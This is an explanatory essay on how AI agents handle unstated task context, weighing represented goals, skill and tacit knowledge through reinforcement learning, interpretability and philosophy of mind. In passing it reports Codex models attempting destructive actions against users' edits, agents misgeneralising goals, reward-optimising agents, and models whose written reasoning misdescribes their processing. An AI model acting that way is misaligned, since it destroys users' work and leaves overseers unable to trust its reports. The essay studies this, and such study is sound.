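# How AI agents handle unstated task context, with or without represented goals

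## Tasks, goals and unstated context

An AI agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions over several steps. For example, it might read a file, run a command, look at the result and run another. People direct such agents with short requests, which never contain everything that doing the task well depends on. Suppose a member of a team asks an agent to clear the old files out of the team's shared folder. She doesn't say whose files they are, which ones must be kept however old they look (such as a signed contract or the only copy of a dataset), or whom the agent should ask before it deletes a colleague's drafts. A new employee would fill in most of this without noticing. Trained agents often act as if they had filled it in too, and researchers in artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind disagree about what inside an agent could explain this. Some point to a goal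 that the agent represents, some to a skill that needs no represented goal, and some to tacit knowledge, meaning hidden structure that guides behaviour without being spelled out.

The folder example resembles real test material. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) evaluates how agents handle requirements that users expect but never state. It includes the request "Delete old documents to free up space", which Sirdeshmukh and Wetter interpret as excluding active projects and files without backups. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding agent, lists "clean the folder" among the simple instructions that can hide commands that destroy data.

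### What a trained agent consists of

Modern agents run on neural networks, which contain many adjustable numbers called weights. The network combines each observation, such as the pixels of a game screen or a request followed by a directory listing, with the weights in a long series of arithmetic steps. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every input, while the weights normally stay fixed after training. The weights determine the agent's policy, which is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into its next action.

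Training sets the weights. In reinforcement learning, a person or a program scores the agent's behaviour with a number, the reward, and an algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes this as a search over possible policies for one that maximises the expected sum of future rewards:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\Big]$$

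Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation averages over the possible outcomes when the agent follows policy $\pi$. Language models, the networks behind most office and coding agents, first learn to predict the next word of a text, and training with rewards usually comes only afterwards.

An instruction is part of the agent's input and affects behaviour through the activations each time the agent runs, whereas a reward changes the weights during training. In ordinary use, someone who wants a folder cleared gives the agent an instruction but no reward.

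### Why a reward is not yet a goal

Reinforcement learning often equates tasks with goals. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe the standard formalism, in which a reward function assigns a number to each possible experience and the agent's goal is defined as accumulating as much reward as possible. This is a convenient way for a designer to specify a task. But it is a poor guide to what the trained agent contains, because the word "goal" then covers the designer's purpose, the number used in training and whatever the agent may represent.

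The reward can easily differ from the designer's purpose. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats the designer who holds the preferences and the agent that learns as separate parties, and notes that the designer may observe more than the agent does. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward only as evidence of what the designer wants, which an agent should interpret in light of the training situations the designer had in mind. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) argues that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. A designer who rewards a folder-clearing agent per gigabyte freed makes this mistake, because free space is only a means to a folder the team can use.

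The trained agent is a further step away. Consider the simplest version of the policy-gradient method, a widely used family of reinforcement-learning algorithms. After the agent takes action $a$ following the history of observations $h$, the algorithm changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size, $G$ is the total reward that followed, and the last term is the direction in weight space that would make the same action more likely next time. Reward enters as a multiplier on the change. Nothing in the formula feeds $G$ into the network as an input, and the finished policy runs perfectly well without it. Whether the network ends up with any internal state about reward depends on what training happened to build.

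Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the computations active when the agent receives it. If a person presses a reward button whenever an agent puts trash in a bin, those computations concern trash and bins, so training strengthens something like "if trash is in view, grab it" rather than thoughts about the button. Turner argues that selection for agents that collect a lot of reward does not change this, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the rewarded goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

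Experiments with the video game CoinRun support the last step. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while dodging enemies, and in training the coin is always at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) put the coin in random places at test time, and the agent ran skilfully to the end of the level and missed it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) replicated the result with the coin in the middle of the level. They also found that agents could cope with coins anywhere if their training coins had been spread over just the rightmost 20% of the level. The failure is called goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent in new conditions competently pursues an outcome other than the one its training was meant to teach. Here "goal" describes the agent's behaviour. The agent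 would run past the coin whether it represented the end of the level as its target or had simply learned to keep moving right.

These arguments support the claim that trained agents need not represent or seek reward, but they don't prove that agents never do. Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that learn no model of the environment, and does not analyse the case where training starts from a language model. The pseudonymous writer gwern disputes Turner's thesis and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, according to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. Seeking reward also doesn't require representing it. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" by its choices, as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, and allows that such an agent might contain no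 explicit representation of reward.

OpenAI's work on its Codex models is closer to the shared folder case. OpenAI found that these models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made while the model was working. When training GPT-5.3-Codex, it therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for not reverting them. It also added text to its command-line tool's prompt so that the model would clarify such conflicts with the user before continuing. OpenAI thus used both the model's weights and its input to protect other people's work. Knowing which behaviour training favoured doesn't establish whether the model now represents the user's work as something to protect or has learned to leave certain kinds of edits alone.

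### Unstated context, hidden facts and ambiguity

Unstated context consists of the facts, constraints and purposes that matter for doing a task well but appear in neither the instruction nor the reward. The constraint in the folder example that a colleague's only copy must survive is unstated context. Two other kinds of missing information look similar but call for different behaviour.

A hidden fact is something about the world that the agent has not yet observed but could find out, such as which files have a backup. The agent cannot learn by checking files that backups matter before a deletion. It can look up backup status only if something in it already makes that status relevant. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter build their scenarios around this dependence. The agent can discover the facts behind each unstated constraint by exploring a simulated environment, but nobody tells it to explore.

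*AURA* (2026) tests language-model agents that answer questions about a scene. For example, someone asks where a colleague is. The location is public, but the person asking often wants to know whether the colleague is available, which the agent must look up in a private field. On 100 questions of this sort, an agent that answered literally scored 0.223 out of 1 for covering the unstated need, while an agent with a separate step for inferring intent scored 0.804. An agent that could look things up but had no such step scored 0.733. Most of the improvement over the literal agent therefore needed no dedicated component for intent, although the language model may have inferred intent on its own. Another language model did the scoring, so the small gap between the two higher scores is less reliable than the large gap between them and the literal agent's score.

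An ambiguous instruction has more than one sensible reading. "Old" files may be files that nobody has edited for a year, that nobody has opened, or that have newer versions. Searching the folder won't reveal which meaning the speaker had in mind, so the agent has to ask or guess. *Tell Me More!* (2024) provides a set of vague tasks annotated with their missing details, and a model trained to judge when a task is too vague and to ask the user about it. When context is unstated, there is usually nothing to ask. Someone who wants a folder cleared clearly doesn't want to lose the contract, and she might find the question strange. The distinction is less clear where people's expectations differ, so Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two independent experts check each scenario for requirements peculiar to its author.

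### Four senses of "explicit"

Much of the disagreement about what agents know depends on whether a piece of information, such as the constraint that they must preserve files without a backup, is explicit in them. Writers use "explicit" in at least four ways.

- It is explicit in the input if the agent receives it, for instance in a notice that somebody left in the folder.
- It is explicit in an internal state if the network has a state for it that can change while the rest of the processing stays the same, and whose change would alter behaviour.
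- It is explicit to an observer if someone who inspects the agent from outside can read it off.
- It is explicit in words if the agent itself states it.

The internal sense needs the most care because researchers set different requirements for it. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several sciences use the concept of representation, describes representations as internal states that respond to relevant signals, result from some processing and help cause later behaviour. It acknowledges that some research on belief and knowledge requires more. In *Inexplicit Information*, for example, Cummins (1986) says that a representation counts as knowledge or belief only if it exists in the running system, can serve as a premise in reasoning and can be revised in response to evidence.

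Cummins also shows how much the observer's sense and the internal sense can differ. His example comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing to that effect appeared among the program's explicit representations. Suppose first that the code does contain an instruction to deploy the queen early. Any programmer can read that line, but the running system only carries it out and never represents it, much as a rubber band carries out the rule that it stretches when pulled. Now suppose that the code contains only an instruction to make a goal of deploying the highest-rated piece. In the opening that piece is regularly the queen, so the running system constructs the goal of deploying the queen, even though a reader would not find that goal in the code. *What Do Large Language Models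 Know?* (Budding, 2025) gives a plainer example, in which no outside observer can read a database of rules but the rules are still explicit to the system that consults it.

Information can also shape behaviour without being stored as an item anywhere. One of Cummins's examples is a fault-finding program that checks capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it checks the capacitors, it carries the information that the power supply works because of where it is in the sequence. Another example is a set of directions to his house, such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon". A person could not work out the location of the house from these directions without a map or a walk, because part of the information is in the layout of the streets. Similarly, an agent that deletes only from a subfolder called "archive" might spare everything that matters because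 the team moves finished work there, but it would fail if somebody used the name for something else.

The remaining senses of "explicit" are just as easy to separate. In CoinRun, the coin is visible on the screen, and so explicit in the input, but the agent still runs past it. An agent may also write that it is taking care over backups and then delete the files without checking. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter ask their agents for a rationale with every action, but to pass one of their criteria, an agent must query the backup service before deleting anything, however well-worded its rationale is.

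Observers make an opposite mistake when they assume that an agent must contain everything in their own description of the task. *From implicit learning to explicit representations* (2022) argues that a kind of recurrent network, one whose activity carries traces of earlier inputs, can alternate between two choices without any explicit memory representation built in beforehand, even though the task seems to require a record of the last choice. According to the paper, a researcher who starts from the description may look in the brain for something that does not exist.

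### Three views of what does the work

The agent in the shared folder might find an old file with no backup, leave it in place and message the file's owner.

According to the view that agents act on represented goals, an internal state represents an outcome, such as a tidy folder in which nobody has lost work, and combines with information about the files to select the action. Unstated requirements affect this choice because some ways of clearing the folder would not produce that outcome. This view requires the outcome to be "explicit" in the internal sense.

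On the view that skill is enough, training has made the agent sensitive to situations of this kind, so seeing an old file with no backup leads directly to a fitting response. The agent may register a great deal about the file, but none of its internal states represents the outcome that the response serves. The goal view holds that one does, so the two views disagree about whether the agent has a goal in this internal sense.

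On the view that agents have tacit knowledge, in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, one internal structure causes a family of related behaviours, such as not deleting a file with no backup, unmerged code or the last copy of a photograph. The structure guides the agent in all these cases, though no stored rule states what they have in common. The observer's sense matters most here, because Budding distinguishes tacit from explicit knowledge mainly by how much interpretation it takes to find. None of the three views depends on what the agent can say about itself, although in everyday use "tacit knowledge" usually means knowledge that a person cannot put into words.

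## The view that agents act on goals they represent

The case for represented goals starts from flexibility. Suppose the agent clearing the shared folder finds a note from the auditors saying they will need every invoice from the past seven years. A good assistant would stop deleting those invoices at once, without any practice, and carry on with the rest. An agent that represents an outcome could do the same by working out which deletions still lead to it. If training had only linked each kind of file to a response, the new behaviour would be harder to explain.

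### Goals that combine

Abel and Ho build their account on two properties of goals. The first is that goals control behaviour rationally, by steering an agent towards actions likely to achieve them and away from other actions. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon trains, eats well and turns up at the start on the right day. Abel and Ho use this property to separate goals from desires, which may have no effect on behaviour, and from habits, which may not be rational.

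The second property is that goals combine with one another and with new knowledge. A runner who also wants to avoid injury still trains but adds distance slowly, and if she learns that regular stretching prevents injuries, she starts to stretch. Nobody has to train the new behaviour into her separately. Abel and Ho present the two properties as the reasons behind most formal accounts of goals, not as a definition of a goal.

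Their example of a rat in search of cheese shows why it matters what gets combined. In one situation the rat's goal is to reach a big cheese and a small blue one, so its best route makes a detour past the blue cheese. In another its goal is the big cheese and a small pink one, and its best route makes a different detour. Now let the rat want all three. If it averages its two routes, the detours may cancel out, and it walks straight to the big cheese without collecting either of the small ones. If it combines the two goals first and then works out a route, it gets all three. In symbols,

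$$\pi^*_A \oplus \pi^*_B \neq \pi^*_{A \oplus B}$$

where $\pi^*_A$ is the best behaviour for goal $A$ and $\oplus$ stands for combining.

The folder task has the same structure. One learned behaviour might free up space by deleting large files, and another might keep anything that could be important. Deleting half of the large, possibly important files would be a compromise between the two behaviours but serve neither purpose. Meeting the combined goal requires an action that neither behaviour includes, such as moving those files to cheaper storage.

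The example is not enough to establish the goal view. Averaging is only one way to combine behaviours, and a network trained on many pairs of goals might learn a good response to each pair directly. Abel and Ho conclude only that combining rational behaviours does not in general produce rational behaviour. Still, the more new combinations an agent handles without further training, the less plausible it is that the agent stored a response for each.

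### Reward devaluation

Reward devaluation is the standard test psychologists use to distinguish goal-directed action from habit in animals. In a typical version, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive while the lever is out of reach, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after eating. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it no longer delivers food. If the rat presses less from the start, its pressing must have depended on the food's current value to it. If it presses as much as before, the pressing is a habit. The experimenter withholds the food in the final stage because a rat that tasted it after each press could gradually learn to stop without representing the outcome.

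Abel and Ho, citing the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's 1985 work, give the example of a rat seeking water in a maze. If the experimenter moves the water and the rat stops going to the old place with minimal training, this counts as evidence that the rat represents a goal. Moving the water changes what the rat knows about reaching it, whereas spoiling the food changes what the food is worth. A represented goal should let behaviour adjust to either change, because the representation of the outcome is separate from the knowledge of how to reach it.

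Passing such a test is weaker evidence of a represented goal if training already covered the change. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) describes a rat that prefers routes to food when hungry and routes to water when thirsty. A network trained in both conditions could store two routes and let a hunger signal switch between them, without representing either outcome. The auditors' note is a better test for the folder agent if nothing like it occurred in training.

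Amir and colleagues also question whether an agent's goal is separate from its picture of its situation. They propose that a goal determines which experiences an agent treats as the same. For someone who only wants to reach the park, every route there is equivalent, but if she also wants coffee on the way, she has to distinguish the routes that pass her café from those that don't. Such an agent would have no description of its situation that is independent of its goal, so changing the goal would also change the description. Researchers who expect to find the goal and the facts in separate places could then miss the goal.

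### What a capable policy must contain

An agent can act on a goal only if it also has information about what its actions lead to. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent competent at a sufficiently wide range of goals must have this information in the form of a world model, which is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

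Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole current state, the probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions leads from every state to every other. The agent itself is a policy without randomness that takes two inputs, the history so far and a goal. A simple goal is a condition that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals chain such conditions into a sequence or offer alternative sequences, and the number of conditions in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The agent counts as competent up to depth $n$ with failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal $\psi$ of at most that depth,

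$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi')$$

The agent's chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how it was built or trained.

Under these assumptions, anyone who can query the policy can compute an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$. For $n$ greater than 1, its error satisfies

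$$|\hat{P} - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For example, suppose an action works half of the time. If an agent performs optimally on goals of up to 101 steps, this probability can be estimated from its policy to within about 0.07. If the agent's success rate is only half the optimal rate, the error bound grows to 0.1. Agents that can pursue longer goals therefore need more accurate models, even if they fail often.

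The proof gives the agent a series of choices that resemble bets. Suppose a robot has a sticky door that opens on 30% of attempts. Its goal is to try the door ten times and have it open either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The robot's first move shows which alternative it is pursuing. When $r$ is low, an optimal robot pursues "more than $r$", and as $r$ rises it switches to "at most $r$". The switch happens at $r = 3$, close to the expected number of openings, so it reveals the door's probability without anyone having to look inside the network.

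The theorem has an exception, since only long-range competence requires the model. If an agent only has to be good at goals that must come true immediately after its first action, no procedure can recover anything about the probabilities from its policy, because the agent needs to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to work.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that broke its assumptions. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

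These results don't establish that the agent represents a goal. Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning produces a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a model and a policy, and their method recovers the model from a policy and a goal. The agent receives the goal as an input, and the theorem leaves open whether any internal state then represents the outcome. They also point out that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

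"Contain" is also used in a weak sense here. The proof requires competence only on a small family of either-or goals, so an agent that had memorised good responses to just those goals would qualify. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers can view even an action policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. A supporter of the skill view can therefore accept the theorem, since learned sensitivity to situations may carry a lot of information about consequences without any state that represents an outcome to aim at.

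Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the theorem's assumptions. The agent may act partly at random, if $\delta$ is below one half. At one half, an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would still count as competent, and its choices would reveal nothing. The agent may also see only part of the state, which brings the theorem closer to office work, where an agent isn't shown which files have backups. But Cifuentes calls this extension somewhat counterintuitive. For the goals in the proof, the best policy is to move mostly at random after the first choice and wait for the required events to happen. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if time mattered, and that an agent whose goals concerned only its own observations would not need to know the underlying world.

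Both proofs also assume that an agent can always return to an earlier state. The folder task violates this assumption, because an agent that deletes the only copy of a contract cannot restore it. The theorem therefore does not cover environments with irreversible actions, and constraints on such actions are among the most important things that people leave unstated.

### Recovering beliefs and goals from a network

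If an agent does represent goals, researchers should be able to find them. Interpretability research, which tries to explain AI systems in terms people can understand, often looks for concepts in a network's activations. The philosopher Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that finding concepts is not enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might represent that it should kill humans or that it should not. Researchers therefore need to identify whole propositions and the system's attitude to each one, because a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

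The folder agent could represent the team still having the contract as a belief or as a goal. If it believes this because it has seen another copy, deleting the file looks safe. If this is its goal, it has a reason to check before deleting anything. A researcher who found only that the agent was processing information about the contract could not tell whether it had the belief or the goal.

Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term challenge for interpretability. The challenge is to build a system that records another system's attitudes over time. His short example log for a chess player lists, in order, the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. The second goal comes from the first goal and the judgement, so the log would record the kind of combination the goal view depends on. Chalmers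 expects active attitudes to be in the activations and inactive ones in the weights. A standing goal of protecting colleagues' work might therefore show up in the activations only when a task made it relevant.

Chalmers uses two principles common in the philosophy of mind to decide what an internal state represents. The first is that a state represents something if it carries information about it, so a unit that responds to cats may represent cats. The second is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. Under this principle, a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true.

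Current methods are better at finding beliefs than goals. Chalmers discusses work on a network that plays the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read information from the network's activations, to recover the positions of the pieces. They could train these probes because they knew the true positions, but there is no comparable record of a network's real goals. A language model's written reasoning may mention goals, but Chalmers warns that such text often misdescribes the model's actual processing.

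One objection to the programme is that AI systems have no minds and therefore no beliefs or desires. Chalmers answers that interpreters can work with less demanding counterparts of these attitudes. In this sense even a thermostat has the goal that the temperature should be 70 degrees. This avoids a long dispute about minds, but it also means that very simple systems have goals. A thermostat at least has a separate part for its goal, a set point that somebody can change without altering the thermometer. Chalmers allows that a neural network can have attitudes even if its design is not built around them, so it may have goals in his sense without any comparable part. He defends talk of goals mainly by what it explains. A description of the algorithm may predict an action better, but it won't give the reason for the action and may miss what many actions have in common. This is a good argument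 for looking for goals in trained agents, but experiments, such as those on networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, are needed to show whether a particular agent has a separate state for its goal.

### Know-how and Ryle's regress

Intellectualism, a position in the debate about human skill, gives the goal view some support. It holds that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. Stanley and Williamson (2001) defend it in *Knowing How* against the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that knowing how is an ability. In a simple version of intellectualism, a person knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. This knowledge is about means, not about what she wants to achieve, but it is the knowledge that a goal would have to combine with. Intellectualism also shares with the goal view the idea that states with content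 guide skilled action, which Hubert Dreyfus's account of expertise denies.

Ryle's best-known objection is that intellectualism leads to an infinite regress. Philosophers disagree about how exactly to reconstruct it. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* that Stanley and Williamson address has three premises:

1. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition (intellectualism).
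2. Anyone who does something employs knowledge of how to do it (the action premise).
3. To employ knowledge of a proposition, one must contemplate that proposition (the contemplation premise).

Suppose a sailor ties a knot. The second premise implies that she employs her knowledge of how to tie it, and the first implies that this is knowledge of a proposition. The third implies that she must contemplate that proposition. But contemplating is also something she does, so she must know how to do it, which requires contemplating a further proposition. This regress never ends, so she could never tie the knot. Since sailors do tie knots, at least one premise is false, and Ryle takes intellectualism to be the mistake.

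Stanley and Williamson accept the action premise only for intentional actions. In Ryle's own example, a clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, while a clumsy person who trips does not. Like tripping, contemplating a proposition can be unintentional. A driver who brakes at a red light acts on her knowledge that the light is red without setting out to think about it. The restricted premise doesn't apply to her contemplation, so the regress stops there. Noë (2005) suggests in *Against Intellectualism* that such contemplation could be intentional but unconscious. But according to the encyclopedia, there is little reason to think this happens every time somebody uses what she knows.

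The philosopher Carl Ginet had earlier attacked the contemplation premise instead. He gives the example of a person leaving a room, who turns the knob and pushes the door automatically. She acts on her knowledge that this opens the door without putting it into words, even silently. Stanley and Williamson quote this example with approval in their later paper *Skill*.

A neural network can act on a represented goal without a similar regress, which would arise if the agent had to consult its goal before every action and consulting were itself an action. The activations that carry the goal affect later activations through fixed arithmetic, and the policy does not choose whether to carry out that arithmetic. A language-model agent may write out its reasoning before it acts, and writing each word is an action. But the network computes each word without first having to write another, so the regress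 ends there.

Later versions of Ryle's argument are harder to answer. One, which the encyclopedia attributes to Brian Weatherson, drops the requirement that actions be intentional and starts from the premise that every intelligent performance shows know-how. Selecting and applying the right knowledge in a situation can itself be done well or badly, and if doing it well takes knowledge of a further proposition, the regress starts again. This is close to the problem of unstated context. A folder agent may have learned both that teams want free space and that contracts matter, but its success depends on the second fact affecting what it does at the right moment. An intellectualist can end the regress by saying that an automatic mechanism selects the relevant knowledge, but *Problems with Intellectualism* argues that this cannot give an adequate account of skilful action. According to the encyclopedia,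 Stanley replies that if using knowledge of facts always required know-how, using know-how should require more know-how, and Ryle would face a regress of his own.

Intellectualists also have to explain why knowing facts so often fails to produce skill. Suppose an instructor points to a swimmer and correctly tells a beginner that she could swim that way too. The beginner has learned a fact about how to swim, but she would still sink. Many intellectualists answer that she does not yet represent the method in a practical way. Critics find the idea of practical representation obscure. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese makes it more precise by comparing practical representations to computer programs, which break a task into operations that the system can already carry out. For an artificial agent, this comparison raises again Cummins's point that a running system may carry out an instruction without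 representing it. If practical knowledge resembles a program in this respect, an agent could have it without any internal state that represents what the program achieves.

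## The view that skill needs no represented goal

A skilled agent may not need to represent a goal if practical knowledge can work like a program that runs without representing what it achieves. In *Intelligence without representation*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2002) argues that everyday human skill needs no represented goal. Following Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he holds that learning and skilled action require no representations in the mind, and none in the brain that an interpreter could assign a meaning to. He exempts deliberate action, because beginners and experts who face something unfamiliar do rely on mental representations.

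### From rules to responses

Dreyfus starts by describing how adults learn a skill from an instructor. He distinguishes five stages (novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert) and illustrates them with driving and chess.

A novice driver follows rules about features that anyone can recognise, such as changing into second gear when the speedometer reads ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also uses signs that she can learn only from examples, such as the sound of a racing engine. There are soon too many signs to handle, so a competent driver adopts a plan, which determines what she attends to and what she ignores. On a curving exit ramp, she works out that she is going too fast, then chooses between easing off and braking. A proficient driver feels at once that she is going too fast but still has to decide what to do. An expert lifts her foot off the accelerator without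 having to decide.

On this account, experience divides situations into finer and finer classes, until all the situations in a class call for the same action. It doesn't give the expert more rules or let her apply them faster. Dreyfus cites an estimate that a chess master can distinguish about 50,000 types of position. *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*, a companion version of the paper, adds that Herbert Simon and other cognitive scientists took this as the number of positions an expert remembers, but Dreyfus thinks the expert needn't remember any.

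He takes two terms from Merleau-Ponty. The "intentional arc" is the feedback loop in which past experience changes how a situation looks to someone, the situation draws a response from her, and an unsatisfactory result teaches her to see finer differences. Her learning consists of changes in how things look to her, with no separate stored facts. A folder agent of this kind would see the only copy of a contract from the start as something to leave alone, without retrieving a fact about contracts.

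On this view, skilled responses tend towards a "maximal grip", the best fit with the situation. A visitor to a gallery moves to the distance from which she sees a painting best, without calculating that distance. An expert tennis player feels her arm drawn into position and senses whether she is getting closer to a good fit with the ball, the court and her opponent, although she couldn't describe that fit in advance. Dreyfus compares her to a soap bubble, because local forces pull the film into a sphere and the sphere itself plays no part in causing this.

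The comparison doesn't explain how a learner registers whether she is improving. In the game of "hot" and "cold", the person searching doesn't know where the hidden object is, but the person giving the clues does. Dreyfus finds a solution in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how animals learn. In this model, experience shapes the connections between neurons so that their activity behaves like a ball in a landscape of hills and valleys. Perceiving a familiar situation puts the activity on the slope of one valley, and Dreyfus supposes that the body then makes whatever movements take the activity downhill. The slope gives a direction at every point, so the learner doesn't need to represent the bottom of the valley. Dreyfus himself extended the model to tennis and calls the case hypothetical, so it shows only how action without a represented goal could work.

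The bottom of the valley might be considered a represented goal, since it determines where the behaviour ends up. Dreyfus allows that it is a representation "only in the very weak sense" that it incorporates past experience and leads to action on that basis. But Freeman's landscape has no equivalent of the separate dial on Chalmers's thermostat, because the same connections make the system sensitive to the situation and determine where its behaviour settles.

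Most of Dreyfus's evidence is about how skilled action feels, which is weak evidence about what causes it. Replying to similar ideas in robotics, Kirsh (1991) points out in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* that fluent speakers are not aware of putting their sentences together, yet any reasonable account of speech must mention their concepts and beliefs. Speed also proves little. Dreyfus argues that players who take five to ten seconds over a chess move must depend almost entirely on intuition, but Kirsh notes that speakers choose among dozens of words in hundreds of milliseconds. Brain imaging has not settled the matter. Dreyfus cites a 2001 study in which amateurs and grandmasters showed activity in different brain regions during play. The researchers concluded that grandmasters retrieve stored chunks from memory, while Dreyfus accepts only that the two groups' brains work differently.

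In *Hubert Dreyfus*, White also reports that critics such as the philosophers John Searle and John McDowell think Dreyfus's notion of concepts and representations is too intellectual. This matters for artificial agents because an internal state could stand for an outcome without being conscious or resembling a sentence, and the experience of absorbed action is no evidence against such a state.

### Neural networks as evidence

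Dreyfus uses artificial neural networks to show how past experience can shape a response without stored rules or memories. In the networks he describes, a trainer pairs inputs with correct outputs. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm called backpropagation adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to the error. After training, similar inputs produce similar outputs. Dreyfus says that the network does not need to retrieve any particular example, and cannot. The claim that it cannot is too strong for today's large language models, which can sometimes reproduce passages of their training text, though they generate them from their weights rather than looking them up in a file.

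Dreyfus also suggests that more sophisticated networks have a counterpart to the expert's perspective. Earlier inputs have already activated their internal units when a new input arrives, so the same input can lead to different outputs. (Dreyfus calls his networks feed-forward, but this feature belongs to recurrent ones.) An agent built like this could treat a draft differently after reading a message from its owner, without a rule connecting the message to the draft.

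Networks can learn from experience without storing rules, but a trained network can still contain representations. Probes recovered the positions of the pieces from the Othello network's activations, even though nobody had written those positions into it.

Dreyfus is more worried about generalisation. Any two things are alike in indefinitely many ways, so training examples never determine which similarity matters. According to Dreyfus, when a network responds unexpectedly to a new input, its designer could equally well say that it failed to generalise or that it had been using a different definition of similarity all along. The CoinRun agent fits the second description, because "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" required the same moves in training. Dreyfus thinks people generalise alike partly because they share a human body and human concerns, which a folder agent lacks.

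### The relevance argument

Dreyfus's older dispute was with programs that store facts as explicit statements and reason from them. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which he wrote with his brother Stuart, traces the split between this approach and neural networks to two opposed visions of the computer in the early 1950s. Dreyfus's main argument against stored facts concerns relevance.

Suppose a program of this kind has to clear the shared folder and stores a million facts about files, contracts, backups and colleagues. Almost none of them matter to any one deletion, and the program can't work through them all, so it has to select the relevant ones. It might select them using another fact, such as that ownership matters when deleting files. But ownership matters only in some situations, and not when the file is a temporary one left by a crashed program. So the program must first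 identify its situation, which requires determining which features of the situation matter. A further rule could list those features, but that rule would have exceptions too. Either the regress continues or the program stops at a rule that it applies in every situation, which will sometimes be the wrong rule. Grouping the facts under typical situations such as "office clear-out" doesn't help, because the program still has to recognise which typical situation it is in.

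In his 2002 paper Dreyfus uses a related argument about memory. The philosopher Edmund Husserl held that a person who sees the front of an object expects a certain kind of back because similar objects remind her of it. Merleau-Ponty replied that the object resembles past ones in too many ways for resemblance alone to bring up the right memory, so she must first recognise what sort of thing it is. The competent driver has the same difficulty when she chooses a plan, because there are too many situations for an instructor to list them and say what to look for in each.

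This regress is about unstated context because it concerns how an agent finds the relevant fact, whereas Ryle's concerns how an agent uses a fact it already knows. The person who wants the folder cleared can't solve the problem with a longer instruction, because the agent has to judge the relevance of each added sentence too. Adding "Don't delete anything important" only restates the task. At some point the agent must respond to what matters without deriving it from a statement about what matters.

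The argument rules out selecting facts purely by reasoning from other stored facts, but it doesn't show that skilled agents represent no goals. A network could detect through learned sensitivity that a backup is missing, then combine that fact with a represented outcome, such as nobody losing work. The goal might even help with the selection, since a missing backup matters to someone who wants to prevent loss but not to someone who only wants an empty disk.

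### Layered robots and a penguin without a plan

Some engineers gave up stored models of the world for practical reasons. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who published a 1991 paper also called *Intelligence without representation*, built robots in layers, each responsible for one activity, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering. A layer consists of small finite-state machines, devices that switch between a few internal states when particular signals arrive. Brooks made the simplest layer reliable before adding another on top. The layers run at the same time, and are wired so that signals from one can replace or block those of another.

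Kirsh illustrates the design with an artificial insect that eats sugar and must escape slow predators. When an object looms in front of it, the module for stopping short takes over from whatever else is running. No part of the insect compares food with safety or predicts the results of its actions, though an observer would say that it weighs one against the other. The designer has built the priorities into the wiring. A folder agent like this might have one layer that deletes large files and another that blocks the deletion of any file with "signed" in its name. It would keep the contract without representing why the contract matters.

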